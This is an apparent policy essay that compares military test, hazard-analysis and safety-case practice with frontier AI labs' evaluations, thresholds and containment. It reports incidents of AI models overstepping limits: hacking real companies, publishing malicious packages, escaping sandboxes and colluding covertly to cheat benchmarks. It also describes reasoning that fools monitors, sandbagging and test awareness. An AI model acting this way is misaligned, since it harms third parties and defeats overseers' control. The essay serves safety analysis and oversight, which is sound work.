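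Results from 2026 point in the opposite direction. Anthropic put eight models into simulated hacking exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 usually wrote that the whole environment was simulated. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, it described the infrastructure as real but the people and companies it encountered as bots or actors.

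A model that recognizes a test may therefore behave better, because it expects to be judged, or worse, because it assumes the harm is imaginary. Testers can't treat a result as a best case or a worst case until they know which effect is stronger. The rates in Anthropic's exercises are also probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior.

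### Break-ins at real companies

Anthropic built those exercises because its models had already attacked real systems. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases after a review of past test runs, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened in environments from Irregular, a security company that builds and runs hacking tests for several labs. In each capture-the-flag exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions wrongly said the model had no internet access, and they didn't say which systems were off limits.

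In the case with the most serious impact, Irregular's fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. The model took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later account, it also deleted records. In its reasoning, the model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on.

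Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise. It then read that staff at the fictional company would install a certain Python package, which did not exist on PyPI, the public site where most Python software is published. The model set out to publish a malicious package under that name. Registering required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model looked for money to buy one, trying payment-processor credentials and cryptocurrency, before it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

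An internal research model, unable to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that this new target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it continued the attack in most of the runs, so the original stop may have been luck. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end its task when its target went offline, and seven more times later in the run, but it had no working way to stop, and it broke into other organizations' systems.

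Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had also hacked another company. In a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026), Meta says that a misconfiguration by Irregular let the model, Muse Spark, onto the internet, where it exploited a security flaw. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account after its investigation.

Google's case dates from May but became public in September. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company's system, and entered two others with credentials it found in public code repositories. Irregular said that its fictional company's name overlapped with a real domain and that some of its environments had internet access by mistake. Google said that Gemini stopped when it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that the break-ins did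 no damage. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

Google does not regard the episode as misalignment. In July, Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents, calling them closer to an operational failure because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September it had tested those statements and changed its view. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies classified 79 percent of them as coming from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly labeled evidence as real in about 1 percent of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to write that it might be, but had little effect on its actions. An explicit line identifying a live host on the public internet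 stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22 percent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Google's conclusion needs the same kind of test, because a model's own account of its beliefs is weak evidence.

### OpenAI's offline training

In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No one had left a connection open. Fortune reports that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark and had been helping one another through an internal message board without OpenAI's knowledge.

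OpenAI responded by halting research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet, and it reviewed each workload before restoring it. According to SecurityWeek, it also redrew its network boundaries so that compromising one workload would not be enough for a model to reach the internet. These changes did not prevent another escape on September 20, when a research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web names into numerical addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

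A month later, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" inside several layers of isolation. The company had its strongest models attack this setup, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. A list of known weaknesses would have missed some of these routes, which is a good reason to repeat such attacks after every change to the system.

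OpenAI also set up an automatic stop for any training job in which monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run, and Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. At that pace, a single copy could take at most about two more actions in 35 seconds, though many copies may be running at once.

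### What accreditation would have required

An accreditation official would have asked Anthropic and Irregular to state the environment's purpose and show that it matched the description. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, which is less likely when one named person has to sign for the configuration.

Some of the checks would have been easy. In the Opus 4.7 case, the machine had direct internet access, so a request to any public website would have exposed the problem. A search for the fictional company's name would have found the real domain. The Mythos 5 case would have been harder to check, because the model got online only after using credentials from inside the exercise. Testers would have had to try every account and machine that the model might reach.

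*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices that Anthropic now asks of outside organizations testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Several resemble range safety. Before every evaluation, evaluators should verify that the environment has no outside connection except to the model itself. They should have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution, because models tend to wander when a target is offline. Prompts should instruct the model not to use the internet instead of saying that it can't. A monitor should end any run that leaves its permitted scope.

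The instruction alone offers limited protection. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope just before the model's next step, but 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier.

A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model insisted that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Range safety officers judge a missile by its track, and a lab's monitor should likewise be able to stop a run based on the model's actions alone.

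These practices mostly address containment. They do not require anyone to validate that a model behaves in the exercise as it would elsewhere, or to record the conditions under which the result holds.

### Where the analogy fails

When the X-62A flew differently from the simulation, engineers could attribute the difference to an error in the simulation or the software, correct it and fly again, because an aircraft does not change its behavior in response to being tested. A model can, so if it behaves differently in a test than in use, the test may be inaccurate in some detail or the model may have detected that it was being tested. Making the test more realistic helps only until the model detects another sign that it is in a test.

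Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it, and researchers exposed the gap by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. A lab can check for a similar gap in a model's behavior by comparing test results with records of real use, much as simulation engineers compare their output with flight data. This works for common behavior but helps little with rare, catastrophic acts, which a lab needs to predict before the first real example exists.

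For a model, containment and realism can also conflict. A missile flies the same way on a fenced range, but a model may infer from a missing or artificial internet that its surroundings aren't real. Anthropic suspects that training in simulated environments has already made its models more likely to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. OpenAI's offline training could strengthen the same habit in its models. This doesn't justify reconnecting them, given what happened when they got out, but a lab has to check whether a model from a sealed environment still acts carefully once its surroundings are real.

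The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access to make a cybersecurity test more realistic. On August 4, it reported that the model had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic now makes isolation the default and will consider internet access for tests of unreleased models only after working out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. A missile test range would similarly require a reliable way to detect and stop a missile that leaves its permitted area before allowing a live test.

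## Hazard analysis, safety cases and who accepts the risk

After a realistic, well-contained test, someone still has to decide whether the results justify exposing people to the system. The US military uses a table that gives each hazard a risk level and sets the rank of the official who can accept risk at that level. The British military asks the supplier for a written argument that the system is safe. Frontier labs have adopted the written argument, but there is no agreed limit on how much risk a system may pose.

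### From hazard to signature

Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 system safety standard, engineers first look for hazards in the design, in the records of similar systems and in the ways people will use the new system. They then rate each possible mishap by severity and probability. The severity categories are Catastrophic, Critical, Marginal and Negligible, and a Catastrophic mishap involves a death or a loss of at least $10 million. The percentages below come from the examples in the standard's appendix.

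| Chance over the item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10 percent or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 to 10 percent) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1 to 1 percent) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 0.1 percent) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

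Engineers next try to reduce the risk, in a fixed order of preference. They remove the hazard if they can. Otherwise they change the design, then add safety devices, then warnings. They rely on procedures and training last because people forget procedures when they are tired or under fire.

An official must accept the remaining risk before the system puts anyone in danger. The program manager can accept a Medium or Low risk. The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, decides whether to accept a Serious risk, and the service's acquisition executive, usually an assistant secretary, decides whether to accept a High risk. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the system's users must also agree.

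Suppose commanders use the drone tool's marks when they choose targets. Over its service life, one drone films 1,000 farm trucks in areas where they are looking for enemy vehicles. The tool labels 2 percent of the trucks as military. The analyst misses one in ten of those errors, and the officers who check targets against other intelligence miss one in a hundred of the errors that reach them. The expected number of mistaken attacks is

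1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.02

or a chance of about 2 percent. An attack would probably kill the driver, so the mishap is Catastrophic and Probable, and the risk is High.

Retraining cuts the tool's error rate, and therefore the chance of a mistaken attack, to 0.5 percent. That makes the mishap Occasional, but the risk is still High. The program then adds a second analyst. If she catches nine in ten of the errors the first analyst missed, the chance of a mistaken attack falls to 0.05 percent. The mishap is now Remote and the risk is Serious, so a program executive officer can accept the risk. To lower it to Medium, the program would have to cut the chance of a mistaken attack by another factor of 500.

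Small changes in the assumptions can change who has to accept the risk. Both analysts see the same blurred image with the same wrong label, so the second might miss half of what the first missed. The chance of a mistaken attack would then be 0.25 percent, and the risk would be High again. The calculation also covers only one drone. For a fleet of 100, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 5 percent, even if the second analyst performs as well as the program hopes. A program therefore has to state whether its figures describe one drone or the whole fleet.

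### Software has no wear rate

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers decide how much checking a software function needs by combining the severity of the possible mishap with how much control the function has. The control categories run from 1, where the function controls hazardous equipment and nobody can intervene in time, to 5, where it has no effect on safety. The standard doesn't rely on failure probability alone for software because software doesn't wear out like a bearing, whose failure rate engineers can estimate from records of older bearings. A software flaw may cause no trouble for years until the right conditions arise.

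The drone tool informs a critical decision that several people check, so it would probably belong in category 3. Because the mishap is Catastrophic, engineers would have to analyze the tool's requirements, architecture and design, and test it in depth for safety. If the same model chose and attacked targets with no one able to intervene, it would move to category 1, and engineers would also have to analyze its code. Leaving this work undone counts against the system, because the program must then record the software's contribution to risk as Serious in the first case and High in the second.

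The method fits machine learning imperfectly. A neural network's behavior comes mostly from its weights, which nobody can review line by line, so engineers could analyze all the code and still not know when the model will mistake a farm truck for a military one. Kapusta and colleagues would add AI-specific evidence, such as tests with inputs crafted to deceive the model, and suggest a shared database of hazards common to AI systems. They also expand what the standard counts as harm to include damage to society and to the mission. For example, a chatbot's false intelligence summary may ruin an operation without directly injuring anyone.

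### The British safety case

Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, anyone whose work creates a risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. This means adding protections until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. Britain's workplace safety regulator will normally tolerate an annual risk of death of up to roughly 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.

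Defence Standard 00-056 applies this approach to military equipment. The supplier must produce a safety case for a given use in a given environment. For the drone tool, the supplier might claim that an analyst can safely use it to search for vehicles in daylight. The supplier would have to list the hazards, show how it controls each one and explain any test results that contradict the claim. A duty holder, a senior person who is personally accountable for risk to life, decides whether to operate the system. If the argument for night flights is weak, the duty holder can restrict the tool to daylight or refuse it.

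A supplier can also write a safety case to justify a conclusion it has already reached. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, which missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had generally assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. MIL-STD-882E does not protect against that assumption either, because the same people would have filled in the matrix.

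JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on "dependable" AI, adds to the existing safety rules, so an AI system that could hurt someone still needs a safety case. Under the policy, each defence organization must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must apply the ministry's ethical principles and gather evidence throughout a system's life. Version 1.1, dated November 13, 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. The duty holder has to decide what is appropriate for each system, much as an American program has to justify the numbers it puts into the matrix.

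### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has an additional review for weapons that can choose their own targets. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) sets out the current procedure, which covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

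The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development begins. They must be satisfied that the design will let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the testing plans are adequate. The weapon goes through a second review before fielding, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official. By then the program must have shown that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, stays within set limits of time and area, and stops or requests instructions if it can't stay within them.

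Some weapons don't need this review, including defenses that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can waive it for an urgent military need. A program that needs the review can't proceed without the three officials' approval or a waiver. That makes the review stricter than the risk matrix, which sends a dangerous system to a more senior official but sets no level of risk that the official must refuse.

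Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the extra procedure might encourage such weapons, because it gives project managers a clear way to win approval. Outsiders can't easily judge whether these critics are right, because Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

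On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether the department issued the update, so the requirements described here may have changed.

Before the deadline, the debate was mainly about speed and scope. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths. He warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident that would lead an ally to restrict or revoke US access to its bases. Military safety engineers would find it hard to place that hazard on their risk matrix because its probability depends on an enemy's decisions.

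In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the directive should also cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. They write that officials still apply the directive's definition mainly to drones and munitions, although the software that commands these weapons is increasingly making the decision to strike. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favors updating the existing definitions. The scope of the definition matters for the drone tool because software that only recommends targets does not need the senior review as long as a person makes the choice, even if that person approves nearly every recommendation.

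Congress may settle part of this. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers a Senate committee's provisions on autonomous weapons and human judgment for the fiscal year 2027 defense bill.

The Pentagon also needs people to apply whatever rules it adopts. In February 2026, its office for the responsible use of AI had filled 3 of its 10 authorized positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which covers an October report by GAO. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) says officials told GAO that AI projects, some of them weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

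### What the labs write

A British safety case covers one system in one use, while Anthropic's August risk report covers a kind of danger across the company's models and many uses. The report concludes that the risk is "low", a rating the Pentagon's matrix doesn't allow for a Catastrophic mishap, however improbable. The matrix would need changes to suit a lab, though, because its top severity category starts at a single death and so doesn't distinguish one death from a pandemic.

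OpenAI introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company also requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. These reviews resemble the two approvals in Directive 3000.09. The first review addresses a real danger, because the model that escaped OpenAI's test environment in September was still a research model.

The UK AI Security Institute has helped write templates that developers can adapt. One of them, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), supports the claim that a model is too weak to add much to the danger of cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, picks test tasks to represent each one, and argues that a model that fails those tasks would also fail at the real attack, an argument that no longer holds once the model passes them.

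*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) is for more capable models. It describes a hypothetical AI agent that is used inside a company and might try to leak sensitive data. A red team builds versions of the model that try to leak data, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop them. The developer must then argue that the red team tried hard enough, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use, and that its estimate of the chance of a leak is conservative.

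| | Who makes the case | Standard | Who accepts it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Program office and contractor | Risk matrix | Official whose rank matches the risk | More work, or a refusal to sign |
| British safety case | Supplier | Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Duty holder | Restrictions or no service |
| Directive 3000.09 | Military sponsor of the weapon | Human judgment and realistic testing | Three senior officials | No development or fielding without a waiver |
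| Anthropic risk report | Anthropic | Anthropic's own policy | Anthropic's leadership | Anthropic decides |
| OpenAI safety case | OpenAI | OpenAI's own policy | OpenAI | The model should stay at its current stage |

Both labs write their own safety arguments and decide whether to accept them. METR's finding that Anthropic's case was far from adequate to rule out misalignment had no formal consequence for the models. A defense program can also pressure its officials to approve a system, but the official who signs for a High risk at least works above the program, and investigators can later identify who signed.

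### The dispute over borrowed words

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the labs adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its discipline. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research group. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that experts should estimate a technology's risks and a democratic society should then decide how much risk to tolerate. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Britain sets the same limit for risk to the public.

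In traditional practice, the limit is set first, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West find this order reversed in Google DeepMind's safety framework, which refers to "a robustness target set based on a safety case". A developer that sets its target this way can choose one that its model already meets. They also object to claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" when the developer hasn't defined the phrase or said how probable such an event is.

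They contrast such claims with safety integrity levels, which industrial engineers use to specify how reliable a protective system must be. Suppose a chemical plant would have a dangerous overpressure once a year without protection, and its regulator tolerates one every 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which requires level 3 of 4. An inspector can check that figure, but could check a claim of "robust safeguards" only if it specified how robust they are.

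Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about "red-teaming". In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organization can detect and respond to it. In AI, the term usually means prompting a model until it produces something harmful, then patching the safeguards, which they consider closer to stress testing. It can't replace methods such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backward through every combination of failures that could cause it. Finding ten ways past a filter is useful, but it doesn't show how many ways remain or which of them could kill someone.

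Their sharpest warning is that military buyers who see the words "safety case" may assume a model meets a military standard when its developer hasn't shown that it does. They also fault the Pentagon, whose Task Force Lima studied generative AI for military use. They say the task force evaluated general capabilities instead of applying established safety procedures, and ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation.

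### Hazards that nobody has observed

The labs' defenders can reply that no failure rate exists for a disaster that has never happened. Engineers know how often valves stick, but they have no comparable data on how often AI models would try to seize control of a data center. A lab that put the chance at one in a million would be making the number up, and that number might mislead an official more than the word "low" would.

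The nuclear industry faced the same difficulty. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, although no commercial reactor of the type it studied had melted down. The study's engineers calculated this with fault trees, which combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. A review panel later found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The estimate was unreliable, but the fault trees had shown that small leaks and operator errors, both part of that accident, deserved more attention.

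Labs can break some of their hazards down in the same way. Nobody knows how often a model will try to steal data, especially if it behaves differently when it suspects a test. A developer can instead assume the model will always try, as the red team in the control safety case does, and measure how often the safeguards fail. If monitoring misses 1 attempt in 100 and the network's defenses miss 1 in 50 of those, 1 attempt in 5,000 succeeds. That is the same figure as for the chemical plant's shutdown system, and a regulator could limit it.

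The multiplication works only if the two safeguards fail independently, and a model capable enough to deceive the monitor may also be better at getting through the network. To show the combined figure directly, testers would need about 15,000 attempts without a success. Those attempts would also have to be as good as the model's own, which becomes harder to guarantee as models become more capable than the people who test them. The labs' defenders are therefore right that some of the numbers don't exist, but they have a much weaker case for leaving out numbers a lab could measure.

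Khlaaf and Myers West are most persuasive in arguing that risk limits should come before the safety case, which can't clearly fail without a limit set in advance. But they overstate how firm military limits are. The Pentagon wrote the values in MIL-STD-882E without the public deliberation that Starr wanted, programs may adjust them, and a sufficiently senior official can accept even a High risk. They also treat the danger of a model acting against its developers' wishes as largely speculative, which was easier to defend in 2025 than after the 2026 break-ins at real companies.

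Labs could work without the missing numbers by treating software as the military does, assuming a high risk until engineers have done the required work. For an agent that can run code on the lab's own servers, the lab would list the required tests before training ends and treat any unfinished test as a reason to restrict the agent. A named executive would sign for every exception.

On military networks, the Pentagon would have to write part of the safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that nobody can show a model to be safe for every use, but the department knows whether it wants one to draft memos or rank targets. The lab could supply test results and known weaknesses, and the program office could use them to argue that the model is safe enough for that task. Someone would still have to set the limit on acceptable risk. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Congress has ordered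 the creation of an AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior Pentagon officials will make policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks. The committee could set a limit for each kind of use before the labs submit their evidence.

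## Testing for capabilities and behavior that nobody specified

Hazard analysis covers dangers that engineers have thought of, and requirements cover functions that a buyer has requested. A general-purpose model has abilities and behaviors that neither covers. Frontier labs have been building tests for these since 2023, while defense programs have few comparable tests.

### What a requirements test misses

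Suppose the drone program adds an AI agent built on a frontier model. Once an analyst has confirmed the vehicles, the agent looks them up in other military databases and drafts a report for the commander. The requirements set a maximum error rate for the reports and a time limit for writing them, and the agent meets both.

The same model may be able to write malicious software, because its general training included a lot of programming. Testers who check only its reports would miss this. The agent may also tend to work around obstacles. If it can't get into a database, it might log in with a password it found in someone's email and then write an excellent report. A tester who scored only the report would count that run as a success.

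Writing malware is a *capability*, something the model can do if a user wants it to. Using the password shows a *propensity*, something the model tends to do without being asked.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases of such workarounds. Some Claude models used URL-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool, and others reached data that required a token or a fee. Claude also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers the behavior much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed in July and September. A test that scores only the final answer may still reward a workaround.

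The labs' own tests have gaps too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

### From a danger to a threshold

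A lab bases each capability threshold on a way that a model could contribute to a disaster. Safeguards apply if the model reaches the threshold or if the lab can't rule out that it has.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Nobody can test either ability directly, so labs use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods or trials in which novices attempt harmless versions of the steps.

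A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried as hard as a determined attacker would. Labs call this effort *elicitation*. Testers may give the model extra tools, use a version that doesn't refuse, or let it try the same task many times. Suppose a model completes a step in 5 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

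or 92 percent. An attacker who can recognize a success cares about the 92 percent, while a test with one attempt per task would report 5. Operational testers have the opposite aim, so even a well-run test with ordinary analysts will usually understate what the model could do for an expert with bad intentions.

A model might also deliberately underperform on tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) therefore examines this possibility, along with evaluation awareness, in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

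Uncertainty about whether a model has a dangerous capability is a reason to apply stronger protections. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping to make such weapons, but it applied the stronger protections because it could no longer rule that out. A military program could use the same rule for the report-writing agent. If testers can't show that the agent is unable to attack other computers, the program would assume it can and restrict its network access.

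OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new ones, so the safeguards must also cover its development.

Google sets critical capability levels. In September 2026, it added lower "tracked" tiers for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*).

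| | Dangers covered | Levels | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research | Separate thresholds, two of them for weapons | Company plans, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | High and Critical | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
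| Google | Several, including weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment | Critical levels, some with a tracked tier below | Stronger security and safeguards |

Thresholds defined with numbers are much easier to check than those that use phrases like "significantly help", which leave room for argument. Anthropic gives numbers for automated research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles to two years of progress in one, probably because of automation. If hardware and better methods together normally multiply a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, they would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81, in a year at the doubled pace.

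### What happens when a model crosses one

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had been preparing for that result. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing.

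On September 30, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, only to selected users, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic's protections for the lower weapons threshold include classifiers, which are separate models that screen for dangerous exchanges, and exemptions for trusted users. The company pays outsiders bounties for finding ways past the classifiers. It also built an automated attacker and compared its results with those of the bounty programs from April 20 to September 11, 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the automated system met its goal of matching or exceeding the bounty hunters' combined findings. A defense program could use such a system to attack each new version of a chatbot before users receive it. Human red teams are usually too slow to do this.

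### How firm the thresholds are

Labs can rewrite their frameworks, and often have. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. It also moved manipulation out of the framework and into its terms of service and its monitoring of users. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law. This framework covers manipulation again, with risk tiers for it and for loss of control.

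Anthropic made the largest change to its policy in February 2026. The earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

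The same revision introduced regular risk reports and public goals for safety work. GovAI, an AI policy research group, welcomes both in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. GovAI prefers an honest statement of limits to a promise that a company won't keep, though it worries that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic can still decide to stop, and on November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

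Google's September revision mostly tightened its rules. The tracked tiers give earlier warning, and Rijo reports that Google also raised the security level for three types of dangerous capability.

A military contract that required a lab to follow "its safety framework" would guarantee little, because the lab could change the framework after signing. The contract would have to specify a version of the framework or copy the thresholds that matter to the mission.

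### Alignment assessments and system cards

Alignment assessments test what a model tends to do. Testers put a model into situations where misbehavior would be useful or easy, then examine everything it did. To test for deception, they might give it a job it can't finish and compare its final report with the log of its actions. To test whether it exceeds its authorization, they put a shortcut behind a clear boundary and count how often the model crosses that boundary. To test for recklessness, they let it find evidence halfway through a task that its work is harming someone. Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises tested the last two tendencies.

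Testers could block the report-writing agent's access to one database, leave a colleague's password in an email, and tell the agent to use only its own account. This would show how often the agent takes the password, but it would test only for a behavior the testers had already thought of. To find behavior that nobody has thought of, labs have another model improvise large numbers of scenarios and flag strange behavior for people to read. Poor results on alignment tests were among the reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

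Good results are harder to interpret. In its August risk report, Anthropic claims that it is very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment, and it supports this claim with four weaker arguments. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior and its review of how it trained the current models each make it only "somewhat unlikely".

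Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they don't share a weakness, but these may share one. A model that hid its aims well could pass the alignment assessment, and an earlier model might have done the same. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes and may be better at acting covertly. An outside check would help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced one in November, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

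Google's report on Argon serves much the same purpose as a system card. It describes the model's training and safeguards, compares its abilities with Google's critical and tracked levels, and covers tests by outside organizations. A commander can learn from a DOT&E report whether soldiers can carry out a mission with a system, which a card for a general model can't show. But a program office can use the card to learn about dangerous abilities that its requirements never mentioned.

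### Red-teaming and benchmarks at the Pentagon

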